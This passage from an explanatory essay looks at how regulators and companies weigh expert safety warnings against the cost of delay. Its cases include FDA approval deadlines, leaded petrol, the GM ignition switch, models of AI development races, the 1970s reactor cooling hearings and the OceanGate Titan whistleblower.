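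An earlier paper, *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008), reported that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA economists challenged the result, and the FDA published its own list of drugs, with the date and outcome of each review. The 2012 paper is the fullest reply from Carpenter's side, covering a longer period and controlling for more alternative explanations.

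Of two later studies, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) used an internal FDA database and found no link, while *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) found one. The table below refers to boxed warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

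| Source | Drugs | Near-deadline approvals compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | 314, submitted 1993–2004 | Safety withdrawals: 5.7% against 2.7%. New boxed warnings: 11.4% against 8.4%. Neither difference is statistically significant |
| Carpenter and colleagues (2012) | 337, approved 1993–2007 | Odds of a safety withdrawal 6.9 times as high, and of a new boxed warning 3.3 times as high |
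| Schick and colleagues | 219, submitted from November 1997 and launched before the end of 2009 | No association with withdrawals or new boxed warnings |
| Downing and colleagues | 222, approved 2001–2010 | 1.9 times the rate of withdrawals, new boxed warnings and safety communications combined |

The FDA's figures are weaker evidence against a deadline effect than they appear. Like Carpenter's, they show a higher withdrawal rate for drugs approved near the deadline, and they contain only 11 withdrawals, five of them among the 88 near-deadline approvals. From those counts, the odds of withdrawal were about 2.2 times as high near the deadline, with a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.7 to 7.4. That range includes both no effect and Carpenter's estimate of 6.9. If one withdrawn drug had moved from the other group into the near-deadline group, the ratio of the two groups' withdrawal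 rates would have risen from about two to about three. Carpenter's estimate is just as imprecise, with a standard error of 5.4. The four samples also share many drugs, so they are not independent tests.

Selection could explain at least part of the difference, because approval dates are not assigned at random. A clearly safe drug may pass early, while a doubtful one takes all the time the reviewers have and would cause more safety problems later however carefully they read the file. Downing also found that drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events, which fits this explanation. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the company's experience, and the drug's novelty and priority status, and repeated the analysis on matched groups of drugs, but they could not measure how worried the reviewers were.

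Some evidence points to rushing. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff described a rush to finish drug labels at the end of a review. Carpenter and colleagues also found that fewer drugs went to outside advisory committees after the deadlines took effect. Specialists with doubts can still use labels and committees to change an approval without blocking it, by lowering a dose or adding a warning. So the deadline probably does some harm, but less than the largest estimates imply.

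### Deadlines that nobody set

Regulators also hurry when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines 3,312 American drug approvals and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, going back to 1980. December accounted for 15% of the American approvals and 21% of the others, compared with about 8.5% if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

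This comparison is less open to the selection problem because an approaching holiday doesn't make a drug harder to judge. In the United States and the European Union, where Cohen and colleagues had data on side effects, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of harm than other drugs. The American estimate is only marginally significant, while the European one is stronger. December drugs did even worse in years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in that month.

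Popular drugs collect more reports because more people take them, but adjusting for market size in the American data did not remove the difference. The drugs approved in December were also no more novel than others. Drugs whose official target date fell in December had no more reported harm than others, which suggests that companies were not timing their weakest applications to come due at the busiest time. The remaining possibility is that reviewers may approve borderline drugs in December that they would have kept questioning in October. That is a form of selection, but it is also how a rush would lead reviewers to approve a drug despite unresolved doubts.

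Cohen and colleagues roughly estimated that December approvals lead to 1,400 extra deaths a year. They multiplied 77 December approvals a year by about 1,200 reports per drug and took 20% of the total, which gives some 18,500 extra reports, and about 7.6% of American reports involve a death. Other assumptions raise the estimate to 9,000 deaths. The calculation treats every reported death as caused by the drug, although a report records only a suspicion, and it leaves out patients whom the drugs helped. But the remedy they suggest would take little effort. A regulator could hold drugs approved in the December rush and review them again in early January before letting them go on sale.

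### What slow approval costs

Each month spent reviewing an effective drug is a month in which patients go without it. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To*. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, the economists Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access under the 1992 law had produced gains equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that the drugs submitted in the law's first decade that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years of life.

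On those figures, the old pace did more harm than the new one. However, the economists didn't count lives saved. They converted the total economic gain into years of life, and that total included the companies' extra profits, so the gain to patients alone would be smaller. The estimate of harm covers only withdrawn drugs and leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with a stronger warning.

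Comparisons of drug safety before and after the law are inconclusive. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* found more warnings and withdrawals in the period of faster approval, but could not establish the cause.

Separating faster review from hard deadlines makes these findings easier to reconcile. The fees paid for more staff at the FDA's drug centre, which had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005, and a larger staff can finish sooner without reading less. A deadline also puts pressure on the reviewer to settle open questions by a set date. An organisation that wants quick decisions can hire more staff and still let a reviewer postpone the deadline for a stated reason, as Kelsey did.

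Even some of the strongest advocates of faster decisions later had regrets. AIDS activists had pressed the FDA to release drugs sooner because patients were dying while they waited. Carpenter and colleagues quote one activist who later said that "we have arrived in hell", because toxic drugs were on sale without rigorous evidence that they worked.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Taking longer to decide helps only if the harm becomes known in that time, and some harms appear only once a technology is widely used. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built their work and investments around it, and changing it is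 slow and expensive.

Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs and found that 32% had a new safety problem after approval. For those drugs, the first problem emerged a median of 4.2 years after approval. Withholding every drug for that long would have done great harm to patients.

The dilemma is weaker when specialists raise concerns early. Boeing's own specialists had questioned MCAS while the 737 MAX was still a design, when a second sensor would have been far cheaper than grounding the worldwide fleet for 20 months. For many of the warnings described so far, the knowledge was also available early, but the decision-maker was unwilling to use it. Collingridge's argument applies to unknown harms. Since nobody can reliably predict those, he advised choosing technologies and decisions that are easy to correct later.

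It therefore matters which steps can be reversed. A company can stop selling a pill within days, but that doesn't help a child the drug has already injured. Withdrawal only prevents further injuries, so the number of people harmed depends on how soon it happens. If 100,000 people a year take a drug that seriously injures one in 1,000 of them, it will have injured 420 people if doctors take 4.2 years to notice, but 100 if they notice in a year. Good monitoring therefore makes early approval safer, provided that someone has the authority to act on what it finds.

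Waiting also has irreversible effects. The FDA can approve a drug next year that it holds back today, but a patient who dies in the meantime does not benefit. When a disease is fatal and has no other treatment, both approving a drug and delaying it have irreversible effects on some patients.

### Going in stages

Staged adoption is meant to let a company learn from use while few people are exposed. The drone company could fly ten drones over farmland for one winter before sending any over the town. If a pack failed, the drone would land in a field, and the engineer would have real flights to study as well as chamber tests.

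Small stages miss rare harms. A trial of 3,000 patients has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects one patient in 1,000. If the harm affects one in 10,000, the chance falls to 26%, and reaching 95% would take about 30,000 patients. Even then, doctors have to recognise that the drug caused the case. A stage must also last long enough for the harm to appear. A six-month trial of thalidomide in early pregnancy could have ended before any of the babies were born.

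The FDA also has a staged route, called accelerated approval. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, while the company runs further trials to confirm that patients do better. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later gave 33 of them full approval, 11 were withdrawn, and 8 kept their provisional status. The FDA took safety action on 36 of the 52, usually by issuing a new warning, after a median of 2.2 years. Only two left the market for safety reasons, so most of the 11 withdrawals must have had other causes, such as later trials failing to confirm a benefit.

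The route gave patients early access, and a fair number of the approvals were later reversed, which suggests that they really were provisional. The risk is that a company already selling a drug has less reason to hurry the trial that might end its sales. The eight unresolved drugs show this risk, although some were recent and their trials may have needed more time.

What happens if nobody acts by the end of a stage therefore matters. Under the 1938 law, the drug went on sale if nobody objected. The drone company would repeat that mistake if flights over the town began automatically in spring unless the engineer objected. If the flights could start only after she had examined the winter's results and signed off, the drones would stay over the fields if the date passed without her approval.

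## Who pays for delay and who pays for harm

If the company keeps its drones over the fields until the engineer signs off, it loses a season of deliveries in the town, but if it moves them over the town too early, the people underneath take most of the risk. So the director can believe everything the engineer tells her and still launch.

### A threshold for waiting

Suppose an accident has probability p and would do harm L. Waiting would remove a share r of that risk, at a cost of C. Waiting prevents an expected harm of p × r × L, so it is worthwhile for everyone taken together when

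p > C / (rL)

If the harm would be 1,000, waiting costs 10, and better packs would prevent half of the accidents, the threshold is 10/500, or 2%.

The director doesn't bear all of these costs. If a is her share of the harm and b is her share of the cost of delay, she gains from waiting only when

p > bC / (arL)

| What the decision-maker bears | a | b | She waits if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
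| All of the harm and all of the delay | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| A tenth of the harm and all of the delay | 0.1 | 1 | 20% |
| All of the harm and a tenth of the delay | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2% |

Suppose the engineer puts the risk at 10% and the director, who would bear a tenth of the harm, agrees. Waiting would cost 10 and prevent an expected harm of 50. But the director would bear the full cost of waiting and only 5 of the expected harm, so she launches. A shorter reporting line or a better memo wouldn't change her decision unless it raised her estimate of the risk above 20%.

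The last row describes an over-cautious regulator. If people blame a drug agency for every injury from a drug it approved, but rarely for patients who died waiting, the agency has reason to hold back a drug with a 1% risk even when patients would be better off with the drug.

An objector should ask for time to test or fix something. If nobody does either during a delay, the delay removes no risk, so r in the formula is zero and no danger, however great, would justify it. The engineer therefore has a stronger case for six weeks of testing in the cold chamber than for six weeks of waiting.

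A balance sheet doesn't show the value of *a*, which includes reputation and conscience as well as lawsuits and lost customers. Most engineers and managers do care about strangers. Analysts have to infer *a* in real cases, so they can easily pick a value after the event that makes the formula fit their account of what happened.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley and other researchers at General Motors (GM) found that tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. One of the first warnings came in October 1922, when William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, wrote to the US Public Health Service that the compound might be "a serious menace to the public health" and that making it had already caused several bad cases of lead poisoning.

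GM and Standard Oil formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive. According to *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, the additive's largest manufacturer was du Pont, a chemical company that owned a third of GM. In 1924 refinery workers exposed to the concentrated compound went violently insane, and some died. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on lead poisoning, and Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, argued that the additive endangered the public even when diluted a thousand to one in petrol. Midgley and his superior, Charles Kettering, defended it.

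In February 1925 New York's Public Health Council in effect allowed leaded petrol to go on sale. Henderson (1925) wrote to the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, urging him to appoint a commission as soon as possible. Cumming called a conference for 20 May. By then, The World, a New York newspaper, was reporting that critics suspected outside influence over the original safety tests. The conference's official task, stated in the title of the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), was to determine whether the petrol raised a public health question.

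Robert Kehoe, a doctor, ran experiments and prepared a summary of the hazards of tetraethyl lead for Ethyl to present, according to a company file that also contains the Committee upon the Medical Aspects of Tetraethyl Lead Poisoning's *Progress Report No. VI* (1925). Ethyl made him its chief medical consultant in 1925, and he kept the post until 1958. Until the 1960s, Kehoe carried out the only studies of the additive's use, and the lead, petrol and car industries paid for them. About fifty years passed before challenges from scientists, courts and regulators had any influence. Later independent research was damning enough to support an international phase-out.

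Ethyl's owners would have borne most of the cost of a delay, so b was close to 1. Their share of the harm depended on who was hurt. The poisoned workers were few and easy to identify, they fell ill quickly, and newspapers covered their deaths. Exhaust fumes gave millions of people a small dose each, and nobody could trace an illness that appeared years later to a particular company's petrol, so a was close to zero for harm to the public.

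The companies also controlled the research that everyone else needed to estimate p. A decision-maker who would lose little from the harm has reason to launch even when the risk is high, and to keep outsiders' estimates of that risk low. Gujarat's factories had a similar reason to hire lenient auditors.

Industry executives also said there was no alternative to lead, which was false. If they had been right, waiting would have cost both drivers and Ethyl much more.

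These incentives explain the companies' behaviour better than the government's. The Public Health Service did not sell petrol, and it had Clark's letter two and a half years before the conference. The burden of proof probably explains more of the government's behaviour, because the petrol stayed on sale for decades while the harm was in dispute.

### The General Motors ignition switch

A faulty car part ought to be an easier case, because the victims are identifiable and the maker can expect to pay. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small GM cars of the 2000s, a driver's knee could knock the ignition key out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. The U.S. Department of Justice described the history in a statement of facts that GM admitted in 2015.

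In 2001 and 2002, prototypes of the ignition switch repeatedly failed to meet GM's specification for the force needed to turn the key. The supplier told GM that fixing the switch could strain other parts, cause delay and raise costs. The engineer in charge, Ray DeGiorgio, did not want to slow production and approved the switch.

Complaints of stalling began almost as soon as the cars were on sale. In November 2004 GM opened an inquiry into possible fixes, but closed it without action in March 2005 because none of them was "an acceptable business case". GM turned down one change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. In *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2015), the record of a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing, Representative Diana DeGette puts the cost increase GM found unacceptable at 57 cents. The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance objected that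 losing power steering and brakes was a safety problem and that GM should fix it whatever the cost, but he was overruled.

GM instead sent dealers a notice telling them to advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key rings. It did not send the notice to customers, and neither of the two "best solutions" engineers presented that March would have improved the switch itself (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*).

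Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM had hired to investigate, traced the arguments about cost to the staff's classification of the fault as a "customer convenience" issue (quoted from his report in GM Authority, 2014). The engineers knew that the cars stalled, but thought drivers could still steer to the side of the road, and did not realise that the airbags would be off. Valukas wrote that cost "would have been immaterial had the problem been properly categorized" (quoted in CBS News, *Engineer's "switch from hell" began GM recall woes*).

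On this account, GM's engineers had rated the harm, L, as an annoyance, so nobody weighed deaths against the 57 cents, and even that looked too expensive. The Cobalt manager was right about cost, but he had already lost the argument about how serious the harm was, which determined whether cost would be considered.

Critics think this is too lenient on GM. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* points out that GM had lost a court case over whether loss of power on the road was a safety defect. Manufacturers had by then issued more than 300 safety recalls for stalling, according to a critic quoted by Time. The facts GM admitted support the critics on one point. In 2005 a senior manager had the word "stall" left out of a bulletin to dealers to avoid attracting the attention of the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). GM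 staff had been trying to persuade NHTSA that stalling was not always a safety defect, and NHTSA had agreed.

Valukas's explanation is convincing about the airbags, because even GM's crash investigators took years to link the airbag failures to the ignition switch. It is less convincing about the stalling, because at least one manager knew that the fault's classification had consequences, and calling it a safety defect could have meant a recall. The cost of a fix may therefore have influenced how GM classified the fault, even though the classification was supposed to come first.

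GM did not recall the cars until February 2014. It acknowledged 15 deaths, but IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) gives a later count of 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries. In a document about a possible recall, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014), GM estimated that key inserts would cost $14.2 million and new switches $37.7 million. If new switches had prevented all 124 deaths, they would have cost about $300,000 per death prevented. The real figure would have been higher, because GM's initial estimate may not have covered every car and no recall could have come in time to prevent every death.

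### Liability, insurance and recalls

Liability is meant to raise *a* by making a company pay the people it harms. How much it raises *a* depends on how often victims can prove the cause. If one in four can, and courts then award the full loss, *a* is 0.25 and the drone company's threshold is 8% instead of 2%. Courts can make up the difference by awarding punitive damages in the cases that succeed.

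GM's lawyers warned it in 2011 that it might face punitive damages for having left the problem so long. Valukas (2014) told senators in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that staff still showed no urgency. Another lawsuit, brought by the family of a young woman who died in a Cobalt, was more useful because of what it uncovered. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the family's investigator took two switches apart and compared them. GM had not done this in seven years of investigation. The switches differed because DeGiorgio had authorised a stronger one in 2006 without changing the part number. GM then took another ten months to issue the recall.

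Penalties were a poor substitute for liability. NHTSA could fine GM at most $35 million for late disclosure, according to Clifford Law Offices, a firm involved in the litigation. That was less than what GM had estimated new switches would cost. Congress had set no criminal penalty for failing to report a defect, so prosecutors charged GM with wire fraud and with concealing facts from a regulator. The U.S. Department of Justice obtained $900 million, about 24 times the estimate, but this came ten years after engineers had rejected the cheap fix.

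Liability works worst for the kinds of harm that specialists often warn about:

- **Delayed harm.** A company that discounts future costs at 7% a year counts a loss 30 years away at 13% of its size, which raises the threshold from 2% to 15%. The managers who made the decision will probably have retired.
- **Diffuse harm.** Someone who breathed leaded exhaust for decades could not show whose petrol had done the damage, and might have lost too little individually to make suing worthwhile.
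- **Harm larger than the company.** A company worth 100 cannot pay for a loss of 1,000, so the most it can bear is a tenth, whatever a court orders.

Bankruptcy can also separate a decision from its cost. GM went through bankruptcy in 2009, and the new company said in its 2015 admissions that it was not accepting responsibility for the old company's conduct.

Insurance can raise or lower a. A policy that covers 90% of the drone company's losses for a fixed premium lowers a to 0.1 and raises the threshold to 20%. If the insurer first tests the packs and charges more for bad ones, the company pays for the risk before launch and has a reason to reduce it. But the insurer needs a way to estimate the risk, and a new technology has no history of claims. An insurer can also run out of money in a large enough disaster.

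A company that expects to pay for recalls has reason to design carefully. Once its cars are on the road, the same expense discourages it from acting on a warning, because the recall is the main cost of doing so. In 2006 GM put the stronger switch into new cars, where the change was cheap, and left the old switch in cars it had already sold. It would therefore help if someone other than the manufacturer decided whether a fault counts as a safety defect, though this would not guarantee action. NHTSA considered investigating the Cobalt's airbags in 2007 and 2010, and decided not to both times.

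A ready substitute makes waiting less disruptive, as SpaceX's Dragon did when NASA had to decide about Starliner. But the substitute may belong to a competitor of the company whose product is delayed.

### When a rival gains from the delay

If the drone company waits and a competitor takes customers worth 40, the delay costs the company 50 but costs society only 10, because the other 40 is a transfer to the competitor. The company's b is then 5. It will accept a risk of up to 10% even if it would bear all of the harm, and up to 100% if it would bear only a tenth. Boeing's promise to discount each 737 MAX if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training had a similar effect, because Southwest would have gained what Boeing lost.

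In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of such a race between teams developing a powerful AI. They note that it also applies to other technologies where finishing first is a large advantage. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

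If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, the safety level comes from a short calculation.

1. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the cut gains it ε × s × e/μ.
3. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. That costs it ε/n.
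4. The two balance when s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that number is above 1.

More rivals therefore mean less safety. With five teams instead of two, each team's carelessness is less likely to matter, but each team gains just as much from skipping a precaution.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the largest risks, because they have no other way to win. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 0.5, that level is 0.6. Letting the leader win is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would make winning worth less than 0.3 to it, so it doesn't try. If the lead is only 0.1, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2 to hold off the challenge, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

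The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More knowledge and more rivals can sometimes reduce risk. When capability matters little and enmity is below 1, teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only about themselves. When capability matters a lot and is private, extra teams can help because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

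The warning about knowledge of rivals' capabilities depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect who wins. Revealing capabilities then makes rivals compete less if they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically if they are close. They found that public information was less risky than private information unless small leads were nearly decisive. Since nobody knows how decisive a lead in a real race will be, the original model is a weak argument for secrecy.

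The teams in the 2013 model also choose only once, all at the same time. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes that this means teams cannot watch their rivals or coordinate with them over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. When the hazard is low, they race. When it is intermediate, both racing and holding back are stable, so two identical pairs could behave differently depending on what each firm expects of the other.

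*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes three AI companies that each count only their own part of the danger their speed creates, much like a decision-maker with a low a, and also hope to win the prize. In Gan's example, racing companies pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, whereas a common limit on research would stretch the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% come from another group's scenario, and Gan set the pull of the prize so that the companies would race at that pace, so the example is not a forecast. Its more useful result is that one company slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its rivals would slow down only partly. Gan also finds that companies would slow down if all of them published their technical findings at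 once, since none could then get ahead. This would require sharing the findings themselves, not just how far ahead each company is.

People may not respond to risk as these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers in a race game in which an unsafe move gained 1.5 steps and a safe move gained 1. Unsafe moves also raised a player's own chance of a setback on winning. Raising the maximum chance from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often players chose the unsafe move. They were more likely to choose it just after their opponent had, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. The researchers looked for these two patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, and the players risked a poor result in a game, not a disaster that would also harm everyone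 else. But if the patterns hold outside the laboratory, making a company bear more of the harm may not be enough to slow it down while it is behind a rival.

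## Regulators, courts, the press and whistleblowers

In Gan's model, somebody outside the racing AI companies would have to enforce a common limit on them. Specialists whose managers have refused to act also need somebody outside their organization.

### What an outsider can add

If the drone company's director rejects the engineer's memo, the engineer can take it to the aviation regulator, which could refuse permission to fly. The regulator can judge the warning without losing a contract if it delays the flights. A court can sometimes halt flights too, but more often it acts after a drone has fallen, by making the company pay damages for ignoring the warning. A newspaper can't ground the drones, but its readers may include the company's customers and the town council.

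To use a warning, an outsider needs jurisdiction over the product, enough expertise to tell a good objection from a bad one, and access to the evidence, such as cold-chamber test results that belong to the company. An engineer who knows of a problem also needs some protection from reprisal, or she may never report it. The FDA had jurisdiction, expertise and access to the evidence when it held up thalidomide. Protection from reprisal hardly mattered because Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug, worked for the FDA rather than the company.

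### The reactor cooling hearings

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Some of its own specialists doubted a vital safety system, and it took a small group of outsiders to make those doubts public. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a book chapter written soon afterwards, describes the episode in detail and with obvious sympathy for the outsiders.

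A large reactor held about a hundred tons of uranium fuel in tens of thousands of thin metal rods, cooled by water flowing between them. If a pipe broke and the water escaped, the chain reaction would stop, but radioactivity in the fuel would still produce enough heat to melt it. The emergency cooling system had to flood the core again within a minute or so, and designers relied on computer programs to predict whether it would. In late 1970 engineers at the AEC's test station in Idaho tried emergency cooling on a small model, and the escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe, which the programs had not predicted. The result gave people good reason to distrust the programs, though the model was too crude to show that a real system would fail.

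The AEC set up a task force. Morris Rosen, who headed the AEC branch that analysed these systems, and his deputy, Robert Colmar, told it that the programs were not good enough to license reactors on. Four weeks later, in June 1971, the AEC issued interim rules that every reactor in operation or awaiting a licence could already meet. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee found that fuel rods swelled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the limit in the new rules. The damaged rods could block the flow of cooling water. The AEC cancelled funding for the experiments the same month.

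Outsiders got involved by using the public's right to request a hearing on a new reactor. In the spring of 1971 Daniel Ford, a recent economics graduate, noticed that the public had 30 days to request one for a reactor near Boston. He persuaded the Union of Concerned Scientists, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to file a request, which it did hours before the deadline. That November, Ford and two of the group's physicists, Henry Kendall and James MacKenzie, visited Oak Ridge and were surprised to find that the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) own researchers largely agreed with them. In December the board considering another reactor, Indian Point 2 in New York, told the AEC that it had serious questions about the interim rules. To avoid arguing the same issues over every reactor, the AEC called a single national hearing.

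The hearing opened in January 1972. The AEC appointed its own employees to the hearing board, according to the foreword to Ford and Kendall (1974), and sixty citizens' groups joined forces on the other side. The groups could not summon witnesses or documents, but after they threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, the AEC released most of the staff memos they had asked for. They also received other documents in unmarked envelopes.

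The groups could also cross-examine witnesses. Their lawyer, Myron Cherry, asked whether any task force member could not personally support its official testimony, and Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. Lauben said that if one quantity in the calculations were 20% lower, a system that satisfied the rules might fail to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses said an error of that size was within the uncertainty of measurement. The task force's chairman disagreed with Lauben's conclusion but conceded that Lauben understood the problem better than he did. P. L. Rittenhouse, the Oak Ridge scientist whose experiments had lost their funding, testified that many colleagues shared his concerns and read out 28 names. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho for an AEC contractor, said the AEC had made his laboratory cut almost everything about what the failed tests meant for real reactors.

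Kendall told the board that many of the AEC's scientists knew far more about reactors than he did, but that "they are not heard". The citizens' groups were amplifying these scientists' warning. They also got most of their expertise from the scientists, which is probably why the AEC's lawyers and the manufacturers never managed to discredit the groups.

The AEC acted on the warning only in part, tightening the rules slightly in December 1973. Its staff thought some reactors might have to cut power by up to 20% until their owners upgraded the cooling, but others doubted it, and Kendall called the changes largely "cosmetic". By then the AEC had told its licensing boards to disregard the cooling question and go ahead with 17 new plants. Opponents had little success in court. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants* (1973) describes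 a lawsuit by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth. In an opinion reprinted by the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), judges upheld the regulator's refusal to grant relief over emergency cooling.

Later experiments were more favorable to the AEC on the engineering. They showed that the 1973 rules overstated how hot the fuel would get, so in 1988 the AEC's successor allowed less cautious calculations. Nobody could have known this in 1972, though, and the AEC had been cutting some of the experiments that would have helped it find out.

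### Splitting the AEC

Milton Shaw ran the AEC division that both developed new reactors and controlled the money for safety research. He was widely thought to care most about the breeder reactor, a design that makes more fuel than it burns. Robert Gillette, a reporter for *Science*, found that between 1965 and 1968 about $12 million that Congress had appropriated for safety research was spent on other things or not spent at all. On the witness stand, Shaw acknowledged that his office censored reports, and he could not name any document he had consulted for his testimony.

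In May 1973 a new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took research on the safety of conventional reactors away from Shaw's division, and Shaw resigned within weeks. The larger conflict of interest remained, because the same commissioners still promoted and licensed reactors. Congress ended it with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which abolished the AEC and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency. The hearings were only one cause of this change, since critics had complained about the AEC's double role for years and the oil crisis had given Congress other reasons to want an energy research agency.

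When the same agency runs a programme and licenses it, every month of delay in licensing sets back its own work. Splitting the agency lowers *b*, the share of the burden of delay that falls on the regulator. This makes it easier for the regulator to act on a warning, but also to be too cautious. Splitting does not give the regulator more expertise or courage. FAA managers, for example, sided with Boeing against their own specialists even though the FAA does not build aircraft.

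### Titan

OceanGate, a company in Washington State, built the submersible Titan to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. The hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder glued to titanium ends. Stockton Rush, the chief executive, often piloted it himself, so unlike most of the decision-makers described so far, he was risking his own life. This did not make him cautious, because he thought the risk was tiny. In a meeting, he told the man warning him, "I think this is one of the safest things I will ever do", according to the BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower*.

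That man was David Lochridge, the director of marine operations. On 18 January 2018 he submitted an inspection report listing 26 items that needed correction or further attention, and argued that nobody should dive in Titan until OceanGate had dealt with them. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), Rush and other managers met with him for two hours the next day, and Rush recorded the conversation. Lochridge asked for more testing of the hull. Rush said that OceanGate had hired Lochridge for exactly this sort of care, but that the two of them now had opposite ideas of the right approach. Four days later OceanGate fired him.

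Other submersible specialists were also worried about OceanGate. They discussed what to do at a conference that February, and more than 20 of them signed a letter urging Rush to follow established safety practice. Many of them belonged to a professional body, the Marine Technology Society, which decided that its by-laws did not allow it to send the letter. A draft reached Rush anyway. He phoned the chairman of the society's submersibles committee to complain and said he was leaving the society. The signatories were experts, but they had no authority over OceanGate and no right to see its data.

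Lochridge had meanwhile complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, that OceanGate had punished him for raising safety concerns, which the Seaman's Protection Act forbids. According to the BBC, OSHA told him the case was urgent because public safety was at stake. In March OceanGate asked him to drop the complaint and pay $10,000 in legal costs, and in June it sued him, accusing him among other things of sharing confidential information with OSHA. The OSHA investigator later called the lawsuit "a big red flag", but he had a backlog of cases and never began the investigation. Lochridge withdrew the complaint in December, citing the emotional toll.

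Part of the trouble was that Lochridge's complaint concerned his job. OSHA could have ruled on whether OceanGate had dismissed him unlawfully, but the Coast Guard was the agency that inspected passenger vessels. The investigator emailed a Coast Guard officer about the case on 26 February 2018, but a forensic search after the accident found that the email had never arrived. The next trace of the case at the Coast Guard was an August 2019 email attachment that listed it as settled. Lochridge had not contacted the Coast Guard himself.

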